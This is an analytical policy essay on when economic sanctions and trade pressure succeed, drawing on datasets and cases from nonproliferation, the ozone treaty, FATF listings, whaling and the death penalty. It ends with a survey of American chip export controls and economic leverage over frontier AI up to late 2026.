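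Researchers can count sanctions threats that are made openly. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe a dataset of 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. If full or partial concessions and negotiated settlements count as successes, there were 576 successes. Nearly half of these (262) came before any sanctions were imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions would miss them.

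The success *rate* changes much less. Senders succeeded in about 37% of the cases where they imposed sanctions and in 41% of all cases, counting those without a known outcome as failures. Many threats failed, which offsets much of the hidden success. The dataset doesn't refute Pape, because nearly half of its cases are trade disputes and its success rate falls to 27% without the negotiated settlements. If pressure achieves far more than the usual counts suggest, most of the difference must come from governments that gave way before anyone threatened them openly.

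### Nuclear weapons programmes

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for such governments. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely, and the United States began imposing them regularly. If leaders consider this risk before they start a programme, those who depend on the United States should be deterred. The few who still go ahead should have little to lose, so sanctions against them should usually fail.

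Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this with worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Consistent with it, he found that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start one. By Miller's count, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did over the following three decades.

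The fall in numbers could have other causes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, and Bell et al. (2023) list sanctions as one of several American tools, along with leverage over civilian nuclear power and cooperation with the Soviet Union. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent countries helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of a general change such as the treaty, which should have affected both groups. However, a country under American protection also has less need of a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan also feared losing that protection, so the pressure on them was never purely economic.

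Those two countries gave way after they had begun work, which seems to contradict the finding about existing programmes. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains the exceptions. From the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan, it concludes that a credible threat can stop a programme if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. Such a government can correct its misjudgement, but one that knew the risk and went ahead anyway will probably not stop when sanctions come.

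Pakistan also shows how a threat can lose its credibility. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear programme, then resumed it two years later because it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan continued the programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### Conditions that favour success

*Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a review from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers more recent American cases. It rates 20 campaigns of economic pressure, from the embargo on Cuba to controls on AI chips and the recent tariffs, on 11 criteria such as realistic goals and support from allies. The ratings are qualitative, and Kilcrease chose the cases to cover a variety of methods and results, so the review can't supply a success rate. But its cases help explain the patterns in the larger datasets.

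*A small and clear demand* has the most support. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was modest and 30% of the time otherwise. Pape, the sceptic, wrote in 1997 that an oil boycott could credibly be expected to make Libya surrender the men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103. Libya handed them over in 1999, under UN sanctions that did not include an oil boycott. In Cuba, the United States wanted the country's leaders out of power, and no economic relief could have compensated them for that. Kilcrease rates its embargo of Cuba a failure.

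*A target that depends on the sender* is more likely to give way, especially if the two are on good terms. Hufbauer and colleagues found a success rate of 46% where relations had been cordial and 19% where they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. A friendly government has more to lose and worries less that one concession will invite further demands. Trade by itself made less difference, with the sender accounting for 33% of the target's trade in successful episodes and 29% in failures.

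Pressure is more likely to work when the target has *few alternative suppliers*, because dependence can end quickly. The United States was Cuba's largest trading partner when Fidel Castro took power, but the Soviet Union then provided subsidies that reached about $5 billion a year, and Canada and European countries kept trading with Cuba. Across the larger dataset, targets received outside help in 23% of failures and 11% of successes. Kilcrease concludes that a sender must watch adversaries that could replace the lost trade as closely as it watches its own allies.

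*A credible promise to lift the pressure* gives the target a reason to comply. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and Hufbauer and colleagues regard the prospect of sanctions relief as an important incentive. Kilcrease adds that Libya faced a military threat. The United States could hardly make Cuba a credible promise of relief after Congress wrote the embargo into law in the 1990s, and restrictions changed more with American politics than with Cuba's actions. The evidence for this condition comes from individual cases, since Hufbauer and colleagues did not include it in their statistical tests.

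*Coordination among senders* has more mixed support. Morgan and colleagues report success in 51% of multilateral cases and 31% of unilateral ones, counting only target concessions as success. Hufbauer and colleagues found no difference on average, although successful efforts to win major concessions involved more cooperation than failed ones. A coalition closes off the target's alternatives, but it takes time to assemble and may agree only on weak measures. Senders also have little reason to seek help with easy cases, so coalitions may face harder ones. In Elliott's figures, the success rate of unilateral American sanctions fell from 63% in 1945–69 to 19% in 1970–2000, perhaps because other countries could increasingly provide what the United States withheld.

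*Allies inside the target* can turn economic losses into political pressure. Nelson Mandela often praised sanctions for helping to end apartheid in South Africa, but Kilcrease considers the opposition's strength and moral appeal essential. Sanctions added to a crisis that South Africans had created. Democracies gave way in 47% of episodes and autocracies in 28%, as one would expect if voters or organised groups pass the pressure on. Where opponents have no power, a government can make them bear the losses. In Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while white people's living standards rose.

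The amount of economic damage is a less reliable guide. In the 2007 study, targets lost an average of 3.3% of national income in successful episodes and 1.6% in failures, excluding Iraq as an extreme case. This difference was one of the study's few statistically significant results. Pape found no significant relationship after recoding the earlier cases, and pointed out that Iraq had lost 48% of its income for over five years without yielding. Very narrow measures also look unpromising. According to CNAS (2019), the scholarly consensus is that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time, and most targeted sanctions, such as bans on luxury goods, about 20%.

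These conditions make success more likely but don't guarantee it. The statistical models of Hufbauer and colleagues explain at most about a quarter of the variation between success and failure. The conditions also overlap, because friendly countries trade more with each other and probably make smaller demands. Still, the condition with the strongest evidence, a small demand, is also the easiest for a sender to choose.

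### Support in the country applying the pressure

A threat is more believable if powerful people in the country making it would like to carry it out. In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre asked why the United States tried to impose only some of its environmental rules on other countries. She found that it mostly did so when environmental groups and an American industry both stood to gain. The environmentalists wanted to protect an animal or clean up the air, while the industry already had to obey a costly American rule and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same cost. DeSombre compares them to the Baptists and bootleggers who both favoured restrictions on selling alcohol, for different reasons.

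Tuna fishing is one of the best-known examples. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and boats caught both by setting nets around the dolphins. A 1972 US law required American boats to kill fewer dolphins, which gave their owners a reason to join environmentalists in supporting import bans on tuna from fleets that did not do the same. When the US government was slow to act, an environmental group sued, and in 1990 a court ordered a ban on tuna from Mexico.

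Dolphin deaths in the fishery fell from over 100,000 in 1986 to under 5,000 in 1993. The embargo doesn't explain the whole decline, since American canners had stopped buying tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins, and the fishing countries agreed on limits in 1992. But the threat was credible. DeSombre argues that such threats work best when both the industry and activists support them and the target needs the American market.

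The same coalition can make it harder to promise that the restrictions will be lifted. An industry that profits from an import ban wants it to continue, and the target government may reasonably suspect that the environmental purpose is an excuse. The United States kept its embargo on Mexican tuna until 2000, years after dolphin deaths had fallen.

Import bans protect domestic producers, but export bans take customers away from them. American chipmakers have complained about this effect of controls on sales to China. In the early 1980s, American companies and their European subsidiaries reacted angrily when the US government tried to cancel existing contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments imposing sanctions to avoid concentrating losses on particular domestic groups. Activists who want an export ban may therefore face their main opposition from the industry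 involved, and a foreign government that knows this can expect the ban to weaken.

### What pressure costs the sender

Even a well-supported measure loses force as people find ways around it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on American tariffs and export controls, reports that China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024. Total imports kept rising because companies bought more from countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Much of this was legal, which shows how quickly trade can change course without smuggling.

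Targets also invest in substitutes. Britain depended more on imported food in each of the world wars than it had in Napoleon's time, but blockades failed to starve it because its ability to make up shortages had grown even more. A country that builds its own version of a product under sanctions may never need the foreign one again. Kilcrease calls adaptation inevitable and warns that it can weaken American leverage everywhere, since other countries see what happens to the target and prepare to be targeted themselves.

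Some targets can retaliate. China, which controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, restricted their export in 2025 during its trade conflict with the United States. The China Focus essay draws on William Norris, who argues that a country has leverage only if it needs the trade less than its target does. When two countries can each do serious damage, they may end up bargaining over their sanctions instead of the policy that started the dispute.

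Economic pressure often hurts ordinary people more than the leaders whose policy it is meant to change. The embargo on Iraq became notorious for its effect on civilians and led governments to look for more selective sanctions. According to Kilcrease, the American embargo on Cuba has contributed to shortages of food and medicine, although both are formally exempt, and has given the Cuban government someone else to blame for its economic failures.

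Finally, a sender can use up its leverage. By 2007 the United States had cut nearly all commercial ties with Iran and North Korea, so it had little left to withhold to press them to give up their nuclear programmes. Kilcrease recommends that governments decide in advance what would count as failure and review each campaign every year, whereas American sanctions have tended to accumulate. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. Part of that gap exists because senders keep failed sanctions in place, but it gives them little reason to expect a target that has held out for several years to give in soon.

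## Does economic pressure work better once a norm exists?

An international norm might create some of the conditions in which sanctions tend to succeed, such as a clear demand. If it does, a government that wants to change another country's policy should help establish a norm before applying economic pressure.

### Two claims about norms and pressure

Setting a norm before applying economic pressure should work for several reasons. With a shared standard, the target knows what it has to do and outsiders can see when it has done it. The pressure also looks less like self-interest, especially if the sender keeps the standard too. Other governments find it easier to join in. Existing rules on chemical and biological weapons, for example, helped governments agree on sanctions against Iraq. People in the target country who already want the change can say they are asking their government to meet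 an international standard rather than obey a foreign power.

The rival claim is that governments comply because they want the reward or fear the loss, whatever reason the sender gives. On this view, norms follow power, because strong countries promote the standards that suit them and neglect the rest. Hovi and Skodvin (2017) argue something close to this in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*. They expect the United States to support enforcing a treaty when enforcement would change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own very little, and to oppose it in the reverse case. Their argument is mostly deductive, though they also interviewed 14 practitioners, observers and experts.

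The best test would compare pressure supported by a norm with pressure that isn't. The largest studies instead test whether governments follow an existing norm more often when somebody adds pressure.

### Minority rights in eastern Europe

When Latvia and Estonia became independent in 1991, they left hundreds of thousands of Russian-speaking residents without citizenship. In Slovakia and Romania, nationalist politicians resisted giving rights to ethnic Hungarians. The European Union, the Council of Europe, and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) wanted these countries to change their laws. The EU and the Council of Europe could refuse to admit a country, but the OSCE could only persuade, because all four countries already belonged to it.

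Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, divided this history into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She interviewed 76 people and rated whether each government's final policy met international standards fully, partly or not at all. In 20 cases none of the organisations got involved, and only four of the resulting policies met the standards at least partly. In 25 cases the organisations relied on visits, letters, praise and public criticism. In the other 19 they also made membership depend on changing the policy.

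| Method | Cases | Policy fully met the standards | Predicted chance of this under strong domestic opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion alone | 25 | 8% | 3% |
| Persuasion and membership conditions | 19 | Almost three-quarters | 57% |

Estonia shows the difference within a single dispute. From 1992 the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities urged the government to let stateless children become citizens, without success. In July 1997 the European Commission raised the issue in its report on countries applying to join the EU. That December, a few days before EU leaders chose which applicants to negotiate with, the Estonian government took up an amendment to allow this. Parliament passed it a year later, the month after another EU report criticised the delay. One member told Kelley that she changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

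These results favour the rival claim. Politicians rarely defended the new laws as morally right, and some mocked the High Commissioner's suggestions as soon as he had left. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, goes further and argues that the conditions for joining the EU and NATO were necessary for lasting compliance in countries in the region that had violated liberal norms.

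The norm still mattered, because the OSCE and the Council of Europe helped to work out what an acceptable law would look like, and the EU relied on them to judge whether a country had passed one. In 1994, for example, Latvia's parliament approved a quota that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens. The Council of Europe said it could not admit Latvia on those terms, and parliament replaced the quota with a system that European officials had helped to design. The organisations never imposed membership conditions without also using persuasion, so nobody can be certain whether conditions would have worked alone. Kelley concludes from the timing and politicians' statements that the conditions motivated countries to change their laws and persuasion guided what those laws said.

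Russia also put pressure on the Baltic states over their Russian speakers, sometimes with economic threats. Kelley finds little evidence that this produced any law to accommodate them, and says it often caused more resentment than cooperation. In 1998 the EU told Russia it would not accept unjustified pressure on a candidate for membership. Russia's pressure is the closest example in her study of pressure without legitimacy. It failed where the EU succeeded, but the comparison is poor because Moscow had ruled these countries until 1991 and could offer them nothing as valuable as EU membership.

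### Human rights terms in trade agreements

Trade agreements allow a broader test. Some mention human rights without attaching consequences, while others let members withdraw trade benefits from a government that violates them. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, compared the two kinds using data on 177 states between 1972 and 2002. Her main measure, which researchers had coded from Amnesty International's annual reports, rates government abuses such as murder, torture and disappearances from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst.

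She found that countries in trade agreements with enforceable terms were somewhat more likely to become less repressive. A government at level 5 had a 47% chance of still being at that level a year later if it belonged to no such agreement, and 40% if it belonged to at least one. These figures account for differences in income, democracy, trade and several other factors. Human rights treaties had no significant effect, and neither did trade agreements with unenforceable terms.

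Hafner-Burton has reasonable evidence that enforceable terms reduce repression a little, but much less evidence that they reduce it more than unenforceable terms do. In the main analysis, the estimated effect was −0.255 for enforceable terms and −0.265 for unenforceable ones, where a negative number means less repression. These estimates are nearly the same size, but only the first is statistically significant because the second is less certain. With two other measures of repression, the estimated effect was larger for enforceable terms, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty.

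Selection is also a problem. In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) object that earlier research neglected how countries come to enter these agreements. A government that already intends to stop torturing prisoners risks little by signing one. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this statistically and got similar results, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

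Her case studies make it more plausible that the terms sometimes work. After trade unions campaigned against forced child labour in Pakistan, the European Parliament asked for an investigation in 1995. The European Commission considered banning imports but instead combined the threat of a ban with help from an international programme against child labour. Pakistan passed a law against the practice, although enforcement remained poor.

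Economic pressure failed with Zimbabwe, which chose to give up the benefits. Hafner-Burton attributes the failures with China and Russia to a lack of political resolve among those who should have applied the pressure. The same norm applied to Togo and Fiji, where the EU did suspend cooperation or postpone funding, but China and Russia were much more important to the EU.

Even an apparent success may have had other causes. Mauritania set up an office whose work included dealing with slavery, and in 1999 President Clinton announced that the country would receive American trade benefits. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* points out that Mauritania had meanwhile recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. Other governments could reasonably have wondered which of these changes had earned the reward.

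### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol set out the standard and the trade measures in the same text. Its members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join.

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how this made joining self-reinforcing. While a treaty has few members, a country that stays out loses little trade and can leave the work to others. As more countries join, outsiders lose more of their trade and members lose less.

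A simplified example with invented numbers shows the turning point. Suppose that 100 countries trade CFCs with one another. Joining costs a country 30, because its industry has to change. Every country on the other side of the trade barrier costs it another 1 in lost trade. (One more member makes little difference to the ozone layer, so the example ignores that benefit.)

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
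|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 + 79 = 109 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 + 49 = 79 | 50 |
| 64 | 30 + 35 = 65 | 64 |
| 65 | 30 + 34 = 64 | 65 |
| 90 | 30 + 9 = 39 | 90 |

A country does better staying out until there are 65 other members. After that it does better joining, and each country that joins gives the rest a stronger reason to follow, until every country is a member and there are none left to restrict. Reaching 65 is difficult, so the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore did not risk cutting themselves off from most of the market.

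The threat of trade restrictions was credible because carrying it out helped the members. Without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members would have lost the industry without saving the ozone layer.

Industry mattered a great deal. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected restrictions at home in any case and wanted their European competitors to face the same ones. DeSombre found a similar coalition of environmentalists and regulated firms behind the American tuna embargo, but the CFC producers also hoped to sell the replacement.

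Trade restrictions did not bring every country into the Montreal Protocol. China and India held back until 1990, when the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for developing countries' transition. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

This case can support both claims. Barrett's account requires a precise standard, since customs officers must know which chemicals to stop and governments must know what membership requires, but it doesn't require most governments to believe in that standard beforehand. Only a few dozen governments had signed the protocol in 1987, and the trade restrictions helped produce the wide acceptance that, according to the sequencing claim, should have come first. The case also fits Hovi and Skodvin's reasoning, because the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and so could expect enforcement to change other countries'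 behaviour more than its own.

### A blacklist without formal sanctions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has set standards against money laundering and, since 2001, the financing of terrorism. Its standards are recommendations with no legal force. It published the first in 1990 and in 2000 began naming countries that fell short, so in this case the norm came before the pressure.

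FATF now keeps a blacklist for the worst cases and a "grey list" for countries under closer monitoring. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), the countries on it have committed to fixing the weaknesses in their systems within agreed periods. Grey-listing does not require banks to stop doing business with them.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks impose the penalty on their own. They treat a listing as a sign that a country is risky and move money elsewhere. Morse finds that this raised the cost of ignoring the standards and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

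*Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of Morse's later book, describes how foreign banks make transactions slower and more expensive for a country listed by FATF. Local bankers notice first and ask the finance ministry or the central bank to get the law changed, as they did in Thailand and the Philippines. The listed government cannot bargain with FATF over the penalty, because the foreign banks decide on it themselves.

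The list's reputation for fairness seems to help. Morse counted at least 18 official allies of the United States on the grey list, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American weapon. In 2019 the European Commission tried to publish its own list, which named Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The EU's member governments rejected it after Saudi Arabia and the United States objected. This suggests that even a very large market needs an accepted procedure behind its list. It also shows that powerful countries can stop a list they dislike, as the rival claim would predict.

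Researchers still disagree about how much harm a listing does. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that money coming into a country through banks and capital markets falls by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP after grey-listing, using two methods, one of which looks for a sudden drop at the date of publication. Many earlier studies found little or nothing, and Lagarda and Verastegui note that results change with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. Morse's estimate of how much banks withdrew also depends on the choice of countries, since the effect disappears in a larger sample that includes countries with gaps in their economic data.

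A FATF greylisting can lead a country to change its laws even if the expected economic damage never happens. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and civil society groups sometimes used the prospect of damage to press their governments to comply. Governments also used that prospect to weaken opposition to stricter laws. In such cases the list works because people in the listed country expect it to cause damage, and it could stop working if enough of them learned that the damage was small.

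The penalty is harder to lift than to impose. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40–70% of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Because banks apply the pressure, no government can promise full relief in return for full compliance.

The laws may not achieve much. Zerden notes that Morse did not test whether FATF's standards reduce money laundering or terrorist financing, and Lagarda and Verastegui make no claim about this either. Even so, this case fits the proposed sequence best of the four main ones, because a non-binding standard came first, then a credible assessment and then economic pressure. It also depended on power. Countries care about the list because banks in a few financial centres control access to the world's money, and those countries would probably ignore the same list from a body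 without that connection.

### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan formally objected, which under the whaling treaty exempted it from the ban. One US law already allowed the president to ban fish imports from a country that undermined whale conservation, and another required the government to cut that country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

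The threat worked at first. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988. It then kept hunting under the treaty's exemption for scientific research and sold the meat. In 1988 the United States took away Japan's fishing rights in American waters, but President Reagan did not ban imports of Japanese fish. The fishing rights were worth very little by then because American boats had been replacing foreign ones for years.

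The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic whale hunt was not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

On paper, this case met most of the conditions in the sequencing claim, including a majority vote, a clear rule and a sender with economic leverage. But Japanese officials never accepted that killing whales was wrong in itself. They argued that the treaty existed to manage whaling and that some species were numerous enough to hunt. Few people in Japan campaigned against whaling, while its supporters had allies in the fisheries ministry and in parliament. The supporters could also present the ban as an attack by foreigners on Japanese culture.

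The American threat to take away Japan's fishing rights also had a weakness, because American fishing companies wanted the Japanese boats gone whatever Japan did about whales. Japan was going to lose those rights anyway, so it had little reason to give up whaling to keep them. This makes it hard to tell whether the norm failed in Japan or the United States merely ran out of leverage.

### The death penalty

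*Politics of International Advocacy Against the Death Penalty* (Sato, 2022) reports that about two-thirds of the world's countries have abolished the death penalty in law or in practice. That is well past the third of countries at which norms have tended to tip. Abolition is a condition of joining the EU, and Sato calls this a powerful tool with countries that want to join. Turkey, for example, abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 2002 and for all crimes in 2004, while trying to open membership negotiations. The concession was fairly small, because Turkey had not executed anyone since 1984.

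Economic pressure worked, but so did persuasion. *The Death Penalty and Human Rights Activism* (McGlinchey, 2022) describes a campaign that began in Italy and united organisations that normally competed. They lobbied governments, visited undecided countries and had former death-row prisoners tell their stories. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in favour of a moratorium on executions. McGlinchey credits the campaign with helping to get many states to give up the death penalty, mostly through persuasion, but does not compare those states with similar ones that the campaigners did not target.

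The norm has had much less effect in the United States, where the EU cannot offer membership as an incentive. Since 2011 European exporters have needed permission to sell certain anaesthetics that American prisons could use for lethal injections, and several drug companies have refused to supply prisons with them. Some states postponed executions as a result. Others found different drugs or methods, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. Executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 11 in 2021, largely for domestic reasons, but rose to more than 40 in 2025. The export controls made executions harder to carry out but did not persuade the states that wanted to continue them to stop.

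American opponents of the death penalty did benefit somewhat from the norm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ended the execution of people for crimes they committed as minors. The majority noted that almost every other country had rejected the practice, though it said that foreign opinion did not control the outcome.

Sato also warns that governments can meet a narrow standard while defeating its purpose. The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 2006, but its "war on drugs" later killed many people without trial. Governments that single out the death penalty may pay less attention to such killings while earning a reputation for defending the right to life.

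### Nuclear exports

Economic leverage over nuclear technology came before the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons and later helped support it. In the 1950s, the United States began supplying reactors to other countries on condition that they used them for peaceful purposes. This was more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made not acquiring nuclear weapons a general standard. The treaty then promised members access to civilian nuclear technology, so it also depended on what the suppliers had to offer.

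In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by agreeing on common conditions for nuclear sales, which they published in 1978. In 1992 they decided to make major new sales only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. Each step made the norm more specific and gave the exporters a stronger justification for refusing a sale. Miller finds that American sanctions began to deter new weapons programmes in the late 1970s. By then the treaty and the export rules were reinforcing each other.

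A powerful state could also override the norm. In 2008 the United States wanted closer relations with India, so it persuaded the other exporters to exempt the country, which had never joined the treaty.

### What the cases can say about order

Governments choose their demands partly by whether they expect to win and whether others will help, so pressure in support of a norm may succeed more often just because governments use it in easier cases. Strong countries may also promote a norm because they can already enforce it, in which case their leverage explains both the norm and the compliance. Selection can also lead to underestimates of the effect. The European organisations in Kelley's study got involved more often where domestic opposition was strong, which should have made them look less effective than they were.

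| Case | What came first | Who in the target country wanted compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority laws in eastern Europe | Standards, then membership conditions | Minority parties, and many politicians who wanted EU membership | Most governments under membership conditions complied |
| Ozone | Weak convention in 1985, then detailed rules and trade measures together | In the main producing countries, firms with substitutes to sell | Universal membership |
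| FATF | Standards in 1990, list in 2000 | Local banks | More laws, with unknown effects on crime |
| Whaling | US sanctions laws in the 1970s, then the ban in 1982 | Few people | Partial and temporary compliance |
| Death penalty in countries applying to the EU | Norm, then membership conditions | Abolitionists and supporters of EU membership | Abolition |
| Death penalty in the United States | Norm abroad, then export controls | Abolitionists, who are strong in some states | Delays, but no general abolition |
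| Nuclear weapons | Supply conditions in the 1950s, then the treaty, then stricter conditions | Varied | Fewer new programmes |

There is fairly good evidence that adding economic pressure to an existing norm helps. Kelley's results are the strongest, and Hafner-Burton's also support this conclusion. There is much less evidence that adding a norm to existing pressure helps. Russia's failure in the Baltic states and the European Commission's failed list are consistent with that claim, but each has another explanation.

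By the time serious pressure began in the successful cases, the sender could say exactly what the target had to do. The ozone treaty succeeded with few early members, while Texas and Alabama still have the death penalty despite a much more popular norm against it. So before pressure begins, having a norm written down clearly enough to enforce matters more than how many governments have accepted it. Legitimacy may also matter, particularly for attracting other senders, but these cases cannot show how much.

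### Results that depend on local allies

FATF's success depends heavily on people inside the target country. When foreign banks grow wary, local banks lose business and know why, and finance ministries listen to them. If the firms involved in a technology could break an international rule without losing customers, they would have no reason to ask their government to comply.

The ozone treaty depended on companies that expected to profit from the rule. A ban on one refrigerant creates a market for another, but a limit on a technology's most powerful versions may leave the leading producers with nothing to sell instead. In that case, they would be more likely to fight the limit than to demand that foreign competitors obey it too.

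Membership conditions depend less on domestic support for the rule itself. They changed policy in seven of Kelley's 12 cases with strong domestic opposition, but they worked only when politicians wanted EU membership. The same method might work for a technology that few people in the target country want to restrict, if the sender could offer something nearly as valuable, but few senders can. Even EU membership was not always enough. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, refused to pass a law on minority languages, and his successors passed it in 1999.

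Such a reward also stops working once the target has received it. When the Council of Europe admitted Romania in 1993, it asked Romania to pass the law on national minorities that it had promised. The Hungarian minority's party had a draft ready that December, but the government did nothing with it and in January 1995 formalised a coalition with three nationalist parties that opposed any such law. The Council of Europe criticised Romania and the OSCE tried persuasion, but neither had anything left to withhold. Romania never passed the law, although parts of it entered other legislation after the government changed. It broke its promise even though an organised party in parliament was demanding that it comply. A government that had made a similar promise about a technology would find it easier to break if no such party was pressing it to comply.

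## What economic leverage exists over frontier AI, and how has it been used?

A government can put economic pressure on another country over frontier AI only if it controls something that country cannot easily get elsewhere. The United States controls more of these things than anyone else, but it depends on allies for some of them, and China has enough leverage of its own to make the US government cautious. Both countries have used economic pressure repeatedly since 2022, though rarely to make anyone test a model or report an incident.

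### Where the leverage lies

Most advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon with light. A developer can buy the chips or rent time on them from a cloud company. It also needs customers who can access its models.

| What a government could withhold | Who holds it | Best substitute | How soon |
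|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | United States | Huawei's Ascend chips | Now, but weaker and in short supply |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | The Chinese manufacturer SMIC | Now, at high cost, with years needed to catch up |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Chinese toolmakers | Probably many years for the best machines |
| Cloud computing | American companies and the countries that host data centres | Another provider, or a new data centre | Weeks to switch, a year or more to build |
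| Frontier models | United States, and increasingly China | Downloadable Chinese models | Days, with some loss of ability |
| Large consumer markets | European Union, United States, China | Smaller markets | No full substitute |
| Rare earths and similar minerals | China | New mines and refineries elsewhere | Years |

The times in the table are rough, and nobody can say with confidence when China will match ASML's best machines. Since 2019, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling China machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Seven years later, SMIC still makes Huawei's AI processors with older equipment, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

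American export controls can apply to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can require a licence for a foreign-made chip if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. It can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

Using this control costs the supplier money. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese competitors.

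### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H800, which stayed within the limits until Washington tightened them in October 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

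President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia could ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, and buyers had to follow export compliance procedures. An outside laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, which let the US government charge a 25% tariff when they entered the country.

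Washington cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted them to use domestic chips. The officials also reportedly worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States.

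China relaxed its position slightly in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, which had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 have been in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending on 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without explaining why.

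Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some chips had reached China without permission, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned Nvidia B300s turned up in a data centre that China Telecom was using.

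Chinese developers could also rent chips in places such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, so no hardware had to enter China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

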